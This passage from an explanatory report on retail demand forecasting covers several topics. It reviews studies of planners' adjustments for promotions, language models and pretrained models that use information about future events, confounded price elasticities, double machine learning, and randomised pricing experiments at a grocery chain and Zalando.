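Large adjustments tended to help more than small ones, which often made the forecast worse. Among the manufacturers' upward adjustments, the larger half were in the right direction 74% of the time and the smaller half 55%, little better than chance. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners need a good reason to make a large adjustment, whereas many small ones are made to show that someone has looked at the forecast.

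### Adjustments in promoted weeks

The four companies' results combine forecast changes made for promotions with those made for any other reason. *Analysis of judgmental adjustments in the presence of promotions* (Trapero, Pedregal and colleagues, 2012) looked at promoted weeks separately, using 18,096 weekly forecasts for 169 products from a manufacturer of household goods. Of these forecasts, 1,515 were for promoted weeks, and planners adjusted 94% of them.

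| Error in promoted weeks | Software forecast | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Mean percentage error | 59.1% | 97.4% |
| Median percentage error | 47.1% | 49.9% |
| Mean error, in standard deviations of the product's sales | 1.15 | 1.34 |

The adjustments increased the error on all three measures, by 6% to 65% depending on the measure. The mean percentage error exaggerates the harm because a forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100% of actual sales, while one that is too high can miss by any amount. If the coffee sells 45 jars and the planner forecast 180, the error is 300%.

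The software's forecasts for promoted weeks were typically too low by 30% of actual sales, as expected from a method that does not account for promotions. The planners were right to raise them but raised them too much, and the adjusted forecasts were typically too high by 16%.

Most upward adjustments in promoted weeks were smaller than three standard deviations of the product's sales, and these improved accuracy. The few larger ones reduced accuracy by more than the smaller ones improved it. Larger adjustments helped at the other four companies, but the findings are compatible because most of those adjustments would not have been this extreme. An adjustment seems most useful when it is large enough to reflect a real event but still within the range of past promotions' effects on sales.

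Knowing the plan also helps just after a promotion, when exponential smoothing still overestimates sales. A planner who knows the price cut is over can bring the forecast back down. Trapero and colleagues suggest this is why downward adjustments in weeks without promotions reduced the error from 0.70 to 0.66 standard deviations.

### How people estimate an uplift

Fildes and Goodwin attribute the excessive upward adjustments mainly to optimism, which planners may pick up from colleagues in sales and marketing. People also find explanations for random movements in sales and trust those explanations when they forecast. But company records don't show what a planner knew at the time, so researchers can't tell from them which information led to a bad adjustment.

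Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal (2019), in *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects*, ran an experiment that controlled the information forecasters received. They analysed the forecasts of 112 management students in Britain and Turkey, who each forecast sales of 12 products about to go on promotion. The students learned that promotions raised sales by 50% on average. For each product, they saw a statistical forecast that left promotions out and 24 periods of simulated sales, which included one earlier promotion.

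They also saw up to four written reasons to expect a better or worse result than usual. These included double the normal spending on the promotion and failed negotiations for a celebrity endorsement. None of the reasons affected the simulated sales.

Adding 50% to every statistical forecast would have been the best strategy. The students' median estimate of the uplift was 30%, and only a quarter of their estimates were above 50%. Their forecasts were higher when the earlier promotion had done well, and about 10% lower with four unfavourable reasons than with four favourable ones.

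It isn't always a mistake to take account of the last promotion. If some products respond to promotions more than others, a product's own record is informative. Let $m$ be the average uplift over all products, $u$ the uplift in this product's last promotion, $\tau$ the standard deviation of true average uplifts between products, and $s$ the standard deviation of single promotions around a product's own average. The best estimate is then approximately

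$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,(u-m).$$

With $m=50\%$, $\tau=20$ points and $s=40$ points, the last promotion gets a weight of 0.2. If it raised sales by 100%, the estimated uplift for the next one is 60%. In the experiment, every product had the same average uplift, so the correct weight was zero, but the students could not be sure of that.

Giving the last promotion too much weight would spread the estimates more widely around 50%, but it wouldn't make them low on average. Fildes and colleagues think the estimates were low because the students started from the statistical forecast and adjusted it too little. In a second experiment with 30 executives, the median estimate was 40% and the mean 49%, which is weaker evidence of underestimation. The last promotion and the written reasons still influenced the forecasts.

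The students underestimated the effect of promotions, while the household-goods planners overestimated it. One likely cause is that the students had no sales director to please. The researchers tried to create a similar pressure by offering some students a shopping voucher if the uplift turned out to be above 50%. This made no significant difference, but a voucher is a weak substitute for the pressure planners face at work.

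### Putting the promotion in the model

Trapero and colleagues also tested whether a simple model could replace the planners. They added a yes-or-no promotion flag to exponential smoothing and let the effect of a promotion spread over several weeks. The model did not use the size of the discount. In the promoted weeks of their test, its average error was 0.886 standard deviations, compared with 0.956 for the company's software and 1.119 for the planners' adjusted forecasts. Using only the fact that a promotion was coming therefore reduced the software's error by 7%, and replacing the planners' adjustments with the model reduced the error by 21%.

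The adjustments still contained information that the model lacked. The researchers combined the model's and planners' forecasts in a regression that could weight them differently when an adjustment was downward or unusually large. They fitted it to 60% of the promoted cases and tested it on the rest, where it had a lower error than either forecast alone or a simple average of the two. The improvement may not last in practice, because planners who know that a formula will scale back their adjustments might start making bigger ones.

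Abolghasemi, Eshragh and colleagues (2019), in *Demand Forecasting in the Presence of Systematic Events*, gave the model more detail about each promotion. Their method begins with the company's forecasters, who list the features of a promotion that they think matter. A statistical test keeps the ones with a clear effect, and the method groups promotions into "states" with different average uplifts. For one Australian food or drink product, a deep discount with a display at the shop entrance added about 19,800 units a week. A shallow discount on the normal shelf added about 4,100. The forecast is then a regression on the last two weeks' sales and the planned state:

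$$y_t = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 y_{t-1} + \alpha_2 y_{t-2} + \sum_j \beta_j S_{j,t} + e_t,$$

where $S_{j,t}$ is 1 if week $t$ is in state $j$ and 0 otherwise.

The researchers compared this with two companies' final forecasts for one product each over a 20-week test period. The mean absolute error fell from 622 units to 329 for the first product, and from 30.9 to 13.6 for the second. The mean percentage error fell by only 11% and 14%. The first product sold about 22 times as much in promoted weeks as in normal ones, so promoted weeks affect the average error in units much more than the average percentage error. The model's main advantage was probably in promoted weeks.

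At both companies, unlike at the household-goods manufacturer, the planners' forecasts were clearly more accurate than the software's. When a promotion multiplies sales twentyfold, even a rough guess at the uplift is much better than none. The model improved on the planners' guesses, but the test covered only two products over 20 weeks, so it included few promotions. People would still be needed, because a new type of promotion has no past uplift and someone has to decide which state it resembles. The two companies plan their promotions a year ahead but usually keep changing them until about four weeks before they start.

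### Language models in 2023

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can read a promotion plan written in ordinary words, so they could make the adjustment in place of a planner. In August 2023, Abolghasemi, Ganbold and Rotaru gave 123 business students and five language models the same forecasting task, using 24 real sales histories from an Australian food manufacturer (*Human vs Large Language Models*, 2023). They told each forecaster whether the product would be on promotion in the next period and whether competitors' activity would help or hurt sales. They also provided a statistical forecast, which for some promoted products already included the promotion.

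Promotions raised the students' percentage error by 3.3 points, after allowing for the level of sales. The increase was almost the same for ChatGPT-4, at 3.4 points, but it was 21 points for Llama 2 and 30 points for ChatGPT-3.5. Some of the weaker models made smaller adjustments than the students did, so they may not have raised their forecasts enough.

A statistical forecast that included the promotion did not reliably help the students. Their error on promoted products was 4.7 points higher with this forecast when competitors' activity was favourable, but 5.6 points lower when competitors' activity was unfavourable. Perhaps some students added an uplift to a forecast that already contained one. The study divided only 24 products among six combinations of conditions, so differences between the products could also explain the result.

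The experiment used language models available in 2023, which are now several generations old, and each model forecast every product only once. The results are therefore little evidence of what language models can do today.

### Current models and written information about events

Language models now use written information about the future much better than they used to. Some have overtaken specialised forecasting models in a large test with known-future covariates. It is less clear how well they handle a retailer's promotions, because most of the evidence comes from other fields.

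*Context is Key* (2024) is a set of 71 forecasting tasks in seven fields, each of which requires information given in words. Its score compares the whole range of a forecast with what happened, and gives extra weight to the periods that the text affects. Lower scores are better. *TimeBraid* (2026) reports these results:

| Model | All tasks | Tasks with information about the future | Tasks with information about causes |
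|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.257 | 0.159 | 0.613 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.225 | 0.089 | 0.431 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.145 | 0.049 | 0.414 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.110 | 0.036 | 0.252 |

On tasks with information about the future, GPT-5.4's score is 69% lower than the older GPT-4o's. All four models do far worse on tasks where the text is about causes, though those tasks may simply be harder. The gap matters for promotions because a forecaster has to know both when a price cut will happen and how much it will raise sales.

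The scores don't show how accurate the same models would have been without the text. *LEAF* (2026) makes that comparison for weather, electricity and share prices. Adding descriptions of events made the forecasts more accurate for all the models it compared. Newer and larger models generally did better, with Claude 5 Opus ahead of Claude 4.6 Opus. Some open-weight models, such as Qwen, often failed to produce a valid forecast.

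*TemporalBench* (2026) covers four fields, including retail, and tests forecasts that depend on events. It found that systems with accurate numerical forecasts did not reliably reason well about events. So a retailer can't assume a system that forecasts normal weeks well will also adjust its forecasts sensibly for a promotion plan.

The text in some data sets is more helpful for forecasting than a real promotion plan would be. In *Overcoming the Modality Gap in Context-Aided Forecasting* (2026), a language model is given both the past and the future of a series and writes a scenario that would help to predict that future. This is a reasonable way to teach or test the use of text, but a promotion plan describes what a company intends to do before anyone knows the resulting sales.

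The largest comparison with numerical models is *WhatIf-Bench*, which has 37,665 tasks based on simulated data centres, power grids, traffic and water networks. The language models receive past values and planned future conditions as numbers in text. Claude Opus 4.8's error was 72.5% lower than that of repeating the last value, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 70% lower. The best pretrained numerical models, including TimesFM-3, had errors 61% to 65% lower.

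All the models did much worse when the planned conditions went beyond anything in the history. Their best result was about 50%, compared with 85% when the conditions repeated a past event. Decision trees have the same difficulty when a shop plans a deeper discount than any in its records. The simulated effects also lacked the random variation that makes real uplifts hard to estimate, so the language models' lead might not carry over to retail sales.

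*Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to adjust forecasts at Trip.com, a Chinese travel company, as a human planner would. The forecasting model TimesFM first makes a forecast from past sales. The language model then looks up holidays, similar past periods and notes on its earlier adjustments, and changes the forecast for particular dates. It can't alter the sales records or the original forecast, and the system logs every change with the evidence for it. In 2007, Fildes and Goodwin recommended keeping such a record, which none of the four companies they studied did effectively.

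The main test covered daily ticket sales on one air route around the Spring Festival of 2026, when sales fell sharply:

| Method | Error over the nine-day holiday | Error over all 23 days |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM, past sales only | 263% | 131% |
| Prophet, a statistical model with holiday dates | 156% | 83% |
| TimesFM adjusted by the language model | 33% | 22% |

Prophet is the fairer comparison because it was also given the holiday's dates. It applied much the same holiday effect to each day, while the language model followed the pattern of earlier Spring Festivals, matched by the lunar calendar. The leading entries in Walmart's 2014 forecasting contest aligned holidays in a similar way without a language model, and that simpler method might have done as well here. The result also comes from only one holiday on one route.

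## Predicting the effect of changing a price or promotion

A retailer needs to know how much will sell under its promotion plan so that it can order stock, but to decide whether to deepen or drop a discount, it also needs to know how much would sell under a different plan. With any model that accepts planned prices, a planner can change the price in week 3, rerun the forecast and compare the results. But this comparison can be misleading even if the model forecasts sales accurately under the original plan.

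### How hidden demand distorts the effect of price

Suppose the store manager who sells the coffee hears about local events that never appear in the sales records, and discounts more deeply when one of them is likely to bring in customers. Hong, Hwang and Shankar (2026), in *From Forecasting to World Modeling*, describe this kind of behaviour with two equations:

$$\ln q = \beta \ln p + \xi + \varepsilon, \qquad \ln p = -\delta\,\xi + \nu.$$

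Here $q$ is sales, $p$ is the price and $\beta$ is the true price elasticity. Hidden demand is $\xi$, and $\delta$ measures how strongly the manager discounts in response to it. The term $\nu$ covers price changes that have nothing to do with demand, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. A regression of log sales on log price estimates

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\ln q, \ln p)}{\operatorname{Var}(\ln p)} = \beta + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\xi, \ln p)}{\operatorname{Var}(\ln p)} = \beta - \delta\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\xi)}{\operatorname{Var}(\ln p)}.$$

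The last term is the bias from confounding, which arises when a hidden factor moves both the price and sales. Suppose the true elasticity is −2, $\delta$ is 0.3, hidden demand has a variance of 0.04 and the unrelated price changes have a variance of 0.01. The variance of the log price is then $0.3^2 \times 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.0136$, and the fitted slope is $-2 - 0.012/0.0136$, or about −2.9. Because this slope includes some of the local event's effect on sales, the model predicts that a 10% price rise will cut sales by 24%, when the true figure is 17%.

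More data from the same manager would only give a more precise estimate of −2.9. The bias goes the other way if the retailer discounts products that are selling badly, because $\delta$ is then negative. If $\delta$ is −0.3, the slope is about −1.1, and the model predicts that a 10% price rise will cut sales by only 10%.

### When the plan is already fixed

A retailer that only wants to order stock for a settled plan doesn't need the true elasticity. If the manager chose next week's price in the usual way, a deep discount means hidden demand is probably high. The slope of −2.9 includes this relationship, so correcting it would make the forecast worse.

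The advantage disappears if someone sets prices without looking at demand. This table shows the error variance that each slope leaves in the example, not counting the noise $\varepsilon$ and keeping the overall variance of prices the same:

| Slope used in the forecast | Manager sets prices as usual | Prices unrelated to demand |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted slope, −2.9 | 0.029 | 0.051 |
| True elasticity, −2 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

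The true elasticity is therefore better when the retailer changes how it sets prices, for instance by passing on a supplier's cost increase or moving the decision from stores to head office. It is also the right one for comparing possible plans, because the manager's knowledge of local events stays the same whichever price the planner enters. A program that chooses discounts from the forecasts creates a further problem, because using it changes the pricing policy that produced the model's training data.

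Ordinary accuracy tests don't show this, because they score forecasts at prices the retailer chose under its old policy, and the slope of −2.9 scores better at those prices.

### Removing what the records can explain

Double machine learning is an econometric method for estimating the effect of a price when many other things also influence sales. It has three steps:

1. Predict log sales from everything on record except the price, such as the season, the store and past sales.
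2. Predict the log price from the same information.
3. Regress the part of sales that the first model missed on the part of the price that the second model missed.

For the coffee, suppose the two models expect sales of 120 jars and a 10% discount in the week before Christmas, but the store gives a 20% discount and sells 150 jars. On the log scale, sales are 0.22 above expectation and the price is 0.12 below it, so this week alone suggests an elasticity of about −1.9. The third step combines many such weeks. The forecaster usually fits the first two models on one half of the data and applies them to the other half, so that they can't memorise the sales they predict.

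Giving the price to a single large model is simpler but can bias the estimate of the price's effect. *Causal Forecasting for Pricing* (Schultz, Stephan and colleagues, 2023) explains that models built for accurate forecasts shrink the influence of any input, including the discount, when that improves accuracy. Double machine learning avoids this bias, but it can't remove the effect of an unrecorded local event, because the event still affects the parts of sales and price that the recorded inputs don't explain.

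Microsoft researchers applied the method to sales forecasts for several periods ahead in a software package, which Goldman and Quistorff (2018), in *Pricing Engine*, describe. Schultz and colleagues, who worked at Zalando, built a version from three neural networks. One forecasts demand $\tilde q$ without seeing the planned discount, another forecasts the discount $\tilde d$ that Zalando would normally set, and the third estimates the elasticity $\epsilon$. For a planned discount $d$, the forecast is

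$$\hat q = \tilde q \left(\frac{1-d}{1-\tilde d}\right)^{\epsilon}.$$

If the networks predict sales of 100 units at a 20% discount and estimate an elasticity of −2, the forecast for a 40% discount is $100 \times (0.6/0.8)^{-2}$, or 178 units.

The researchers compared this model with Zalando's existing type of network, whose forecast can only rise as the discount deepens. They first simulated about 4,500 articles whose discounts grew when stock was selling too slowly. At the discounts the simulated retailer chose, the average error was 10.0 units for the new model and 11.5 for the existing one, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. At other discounts between 0% and 50%, the errors rose to 12.4 and 16.3. A version of the new model without the network that forecasts the discount had an error of 11.0 at the chosen discounts but 20.5 at the others. The usual accuracy test,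 which uses only the discounts a retailer chose, would not have revealed this version's main fault.

They then used real sales from cyber week, which includes Black Friday and has unusually deep discounts. They trained each model once on the full history and once with earlier cyber weeks, and the weeks on either side, replaced by ordinary ones. The table uses Zalando's usual error measure:

| Cyber week | Existing network, full history | Double machine learning, full history | Existing network, no past cyber weeks | Double machine learning, no past cyber weeks |
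|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 57.3% | 61.9% | 63.2% | 63.6% |
| 2020 | 57.4% | 62.5% | 88.1% | 65.9% |
| 2022 | 54.7% | 60.0% | 80.0% | 61.5% |

With the full history, the existing network's error was 7% to 9% lower than that of double machine learning. This supports the view that a forecast needs no causal estimate when prices and promotions are planned in the usual way. Without past cyber weeks, double machine learning's error was 23% to 25% lower than the network's in two of the three years and about the same in 2019.

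Removing the past cyber weeks from the training data removes all examples of Black Friday shopping along with the deep discounts. The test therefore measures how well the models forecast an unfamiliar event as much as how well they estimate the effect of a price. Zalando also chose the cyber week discounts itself, so nobody knows what the same articles would have sold at other prices.

### Accurate forecasts with the wrong response to price

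Hong and colleagues tested whether accurate forecasting models also predict the effect of a price change on supermarket sales. They used 156 weeks of data from Dominick's for 60 snack crackers and 60 breakfast cereals, and held back the last 16 weeks. They then raised the input prices by 10% and checked whether each model predicted lower sales. TabPFN, TabICL-v2 and TabFM are pretrained models for data in tables.

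| Model | Crackers: forecast WMAPE | Crackers: correct direction | Cereals: forecast WMAPE | Cereals: correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 36.8% | 83% | 49.9% | 94% |
| TabPFN | 38.3% | 84% | 38.0% | 79% |
| LightGBM | 38.9% | 92% | 36.7% | 84% |
| TabICL-v2 | 43.7% | 85% | 41.3% | 89% |
| TabFM | 48.4% | 84% | 49.4% | 87% |
| Double machine learning | 46.3% | 100% | 44.2% | 100% |

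Chronos-2 had the most accurate forecasts for crackers but predicted the direction of the effect correctly least often. For cereals, its forecasts were the least accurate, yet it got the direction right more often than any other method except double machine learning. Forecast accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a model gets even the direction of an effect right.

The perfect score for double machine learning overstates its advantage over the other models, because the method estimated one set of price effects for all the products in a category. If the overall estimate has the right sign, nearly every individual prediction will too. The other models can estimate a different effect for each product and week, so they have more chances to get the sign wrong.

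The direction test also can't detect the bias in the coffee example, because slopes of −2.9 and −2 both predict lower sales after a price rise.

To measure the errors, the researchers needed to know sales at prices that no store had charged. They simulated three years of weekly sales for 40 facial-tissue products in 731 stores, with prices and promotions modelled on real records. In one version, discounts were deeper when hidden demand was high, and in the other they were unrelated to it. The researchers then raised or lowered the prices of individual products or whole brands by 10% and compared the predicted percentage change in sales with the true one.

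More training data generally reduced the forecast error, with or without confounding. It also generally reduced the error in the predicted effect of price when there was no confounding, but with confounding that error stayed the same or grew. The slope formula implies this pattern. A retailer can't fix a biased price effect by using a longer sales history or adding stores that set prices in the same way.

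### Price changes that have nothing to do with demand

One remedy is to look only at price changes with an outside cause. Economists call such a cause an instrument. It has to change the price, be unrelated to hidden demand and affect sales only through the price. The wholesale cost of coffee might qualify. If a cost increase raises the shelf price by 5% and sales then fall by about 10%, the elasticity is about −2, provided that costs don't tend to rise when local events are on. For an instrument $c$, the estimate is

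$$\hat\beta = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\ln q,\, c)}{\operatorname{Cov}(\ln p,\, c)}.$$

The simulated data contain two valid instruments: the cost to the chain, which determines the regular price, and a random number that affects the depth of each promotion. Hong and colleagues gave them to the models in two forms. In the first, they regressed prices on the instruments and other recorded information, and supplied the part of the price that this regression left unexplained, known as the residual. In the second, they simply added the instruments as extra inputs. These are the errors in the predicted effect of price:

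| Model | No confounding | Confounding | Confounding, with residuals | Confounding, with raw instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 6.6% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 15.3% |
| TabPFN | 5.2% | 9.4% | 5.2% | 19.3% |
| TabICL-v2 | 5.4% | 7.7% | 5.2% | 17.9% |
| TabFM | 7.2% | 6.4% | 5.9% | 12.3% |
| CCPFN | 7.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% | 12.8% |
| Chronos-2 | 9.7% | 8.3% | 7.9% | 8.8% |

The residuals help because they contain the extra discount the retailer gave in response to hidden demand. A model that holds the residual fixed while the price changes is in effect comparing weeks with similar hidden demand.

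Raw instruments made every model worse at predicting the effect of price, and the slope formula suggests why. Once a model includes the cost, the remaining price changes come mostly from the manager's response to demand. In the coffee example, suppose the cost explains half of the price variation that is unrelated to demand. The variance of the log price for a given cost falls from 0.0136 to 0.0086, and the fitted slope moves from −2.9 to −3.4. The price also becomes a clearer signal of hidden demand, so the sales forecast improves. Adding the raw instruments likewise cut LightGBM's forecast error from 33.5% to 30.6%. A forecaster who kept the instruments for that gain in accuracy would have made the predicted effect of price much worse.

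CCPFN gained nothing from its pretraining for causal questions, probably because the data in its training examples included every factor affecting both price and sales. Chronos-2's error was, oddly, lower with confounding than without it, possibly because its forecasts usually respond too weakly to prices and the bias from hidden demand partly offsets this.

Double machine learning used the instruments directly and had an error of 4.6% with confounding. Even a model using the true demand equation would have had an error of 4.2%, because the recorded prices were rounded. But the simulation suits double machine learning, which can fit the form of the demand equation well. The instruments are also valid by design, and valid instruments are much harder to find in real data.

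### Asking pretrained models what would happen

Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, tested four pretrained models on artificial series in which a third factor influenced both an input and the outcome. Each model forecast the outcome with a lower and a higher future input, and Bai took the difference between the two forecasts as the model's estimate of the input's effect. The true effect was 1. Bai then repeated the test with a history in which the input varied at random. A model that estimated the effect correctly would produce the same estimate in both tests, so the gap between its estimates measures the bias from confounding.

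| Model | Third factor hidden | Its past supplied | Its past and future supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| TiRex-2 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| TabPFN-TS | 0.57 | cannot use it | 0.50 |
| TimesFM-2.5 with XReg | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.78 |

(Bai tested the last two models on fewer combinations of settings, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows.)

No method could have avoided the bias when the third factor was hidden. Given the factor's past and future values, an ordinary regression had a gap of about zero, but none of the pretrained models came close to that. In retail, the third factor might be a television campaign that the company times to coincide with its discounts. Adding the campaign schedule to the inputs would improve Chronos-2's estimate of the discount's effect but would not fully correct it. TiRex-2 had a different fault. Supplying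 the third factor lowered its estimate from 0.97 to 0.63 even when the input had varied at random, as though the model then gave less weight to the input under study.

When the input had no influence on the outcome, the models still estimated an effect of between 0.44 and 0.72 with a confounded history, but estimated zero with a random one. A retailer with a confounded history could therefore see an apparent benefit from a discount that had not increased sales.

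Further training removed much of the bias from Chronos-2. Bai trained it for less than ten minutes on a laptop, using 3,000 artificial series in which the input varied at random. The gap shrank by 78% when the model received only the third factor's past values, and by 82% when it also received the future values. But the model's average error on ordinary hourly series rose by 47%. Bai reduced this side effect by adjusting only a small set of added weights and mixing in artificial series like those from the original training. The gap then shrank by 52% and 61% in the same two cases, and the average error rose by only 1.4%.

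The milder version brought Chronos-2 to about the level of an ordinary regression, but its estimates were still wrong. It estimated an effect of 0.41 where none existed, compared with 0.47 before the extra training. On measurements from a wind tunnel whose fans the experimenters had varied at random, its predictions still responded too weakly. On measurements from a similar apparatus with coloured lights, they responded too strongly.

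None of Bai's data came from retail, so the sizes of these gaps are weak evidence about supermarket prices. In Hong and colleagues' simulated stores, confounding did not increase Chronos-2's error. But the reason for the bias applies to retail too, because the models learned to predict what usually accompanies a given input, and a retailer's past prices also coincided with other influences on sales.

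### Deeper discounts and first promotions

Even without confounding, past sales may contain no example of what the retailer plans to do. Suppose the largest past discount on coffee was 20%, which raised sales from 90 jars to 157, and the manager now plans a discount of 50%. A regression with a constant elasticity of −2.5 forecasts 509 jars. A model in which the extra sales grow in proportion to the discount forecasts 258. A decision tree forecasts 157, the same as for 20% off. All three models give the same forecasts at the regular price and at 20% off, so the past data can't show which is right.

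*CovNovBench*, a benchmark by researchers at Amazon and the University of Washington, measures how six pretrained models perform in such cases. It separates three situations, each of which has a counterpart in retail:

| Situation in the benchmark | Retail counterpart |
|---|---|
| A numerical input goes outside its past range | A deeper discount than any before |
| A new type of action follows others | A first "buy one, get one free" after ordinary price cuts |
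| An action follows a history without any | A product's first promotion |

The benchmark has 88,476 series of simulated tumour growth, river flow and hospital patients' records. In 52 of 54 comparisons, a model's error was higher when the planned inputs went outside past experience than when they stayed within it on the same data set. On the river data, every model's error grew as the inputs moved further from their past range. Many predictions of whether the outcome would rise or fall were little better than guesses.

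When simulated tumours received their first treatment, errors were about 24 to 57 times as large as in familiar conditions, but they rose much less on real hospital data. The simulated treatments are designed to have strong effects, and a model can't estimate how strong without past treatments to learn from. A typical first promotion would probably cause a smaller error, although one that multiplies sales twentyfold might not.

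The benchmark's definition of a new action is based on a single series, but a retailer can also look at what similar coffees sold in their first promotions. A first promotion is therefore easier to forecast than a discount deeper than any the retailer has tried on any product. To forecast the deeper discount, a forecaster has to assume the shape of the sales response or run a trial in a few stores.

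### Randomised price tests

Setting prices at random removes confounding, because random prices can't depend on hidden demand. *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Cannot Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities* (Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos, 2024) analyses an experiment of this kind at a grocery chain in the American Midwest. Over 35 weeks, the chain set 389,890 random prices for 409 products in 82 stores, mostly by raising or lowering the previous price by up to 20%. Another 34 stores set prices as usual.

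The random prices gave an average elasticity of −0.34, while the usual prices at the other stores gave −1.97. A 10% price rise would reduce sales by 3% at the first elasticity and by 17% at the second. Differences between the two groups of stores don't explain the gap, since the stores with random prices had an elasticity of −2.05 before the experiment began.

Part of the gap comes from treating a promotion as just a price cut. Before the experiment, 93% of price changes were temporary promotions. When the researchers allowed for whether a promotion was running, the elasticity from the usual prices moved to −1.08, while the experimental one hardly changed. They also tried several instruments, including wholesale prices, producer price indices and prices in the chain's other stores. None convincingly closed the gap, which suggests that real instruments may not work as well as the simulated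 ones did.

The Unjournal's *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Does Not Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities*, a set of expert reviews of the study, questions whether an elasticity of −0.34 is believable. One reviewer, Lars Roemheld, calculates that at this elasticity a 20% price rise would increase revenue by about 12%, and most of the increase would be profit. Supermarkets typically have net margins of only 2% to 3%, so it would be strange for a chain to forgo so much profit. Roemheld suggests that some stores may not have applied the assigned prices, that products whose prices fell may have sold out, or that shoppers may not have noticed price changes without a promotional sign.

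Another reviewer points out that elasticity may depend on the price level, so estimates from the experiment and from the usual prices could differ and both be correct. This seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Bray and colleagues found the same pattern when they analysed prices above and below the usual level separately.

If shoppers did overlook the changes, −0.34 may be right for an unannounced change to a shelf price but too close to zero for an advertised discount. Nor is −1.97 a reliable guide to the effect of an extra promotion, because it also reflects whatever led the chain to promote when it did. To measure the effect of a promotion, the chain would have to randomise the price cut, sign and advertisement together.

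Zalando has run randomised tests of a pricing system that uses forecasts. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* describes a program for sales events. LightGBM forecasts daily demand at each possible discount, and a second step picks the discount with the best mix of revenue and long-term profit. To choose the forecasting model, Zalando compared errors at the discounts it had used, which shows little about how accurate the forecasts are at other discounts.

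A simulation in the same paper illustrates the risk. The researchers trained two versions of LightGBM with different error measures, and their forecast errors were within 2% of each other. They then let each version choose discounts and compared the results with what perfect forecasts would have achieved. The first version promised 115% of the benchmark profit during the week and delivered 93%. The second, trained with an error measure better suited to skewed sales data, promised 94% and delivered 92%. A program that searches for the most profitable discount tends to pick the ones whose sales the model has overestimated, so errors that roughly cancel out in an ordinary forecast don't cancel out here. (The first version still delivered slightly more profit in that week, though less revenue, so the second was more reliable rather than clearly better.)

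Zalando then tested the program on real customers in 23 experiments across 12 European countries in 2023 and 2024. It assigned articles at random either to the program's discounts or to the previous ones, which staff had partly set by hand. It tried to keep similar articles in the same group, so that a discount in one group wouldn't take sales from similar articles in the other. The program increased profit by an average of 6%, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 11%. The changes in revenue and items sold were too small to distinguish from zero.

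Each experiment compared two entire pricing systems, so the 6% includes the benefit of a better method for choosing discounts as well as any benefit from better forecasts. The experiments lasted about a week on average, which is too short to show whether some of the profit came at the expense of later sales. To test the forecasts themselves, Zalando would have to randomly assign different discounts to similar articles and check whether the difference in sales matched the model's prediction.
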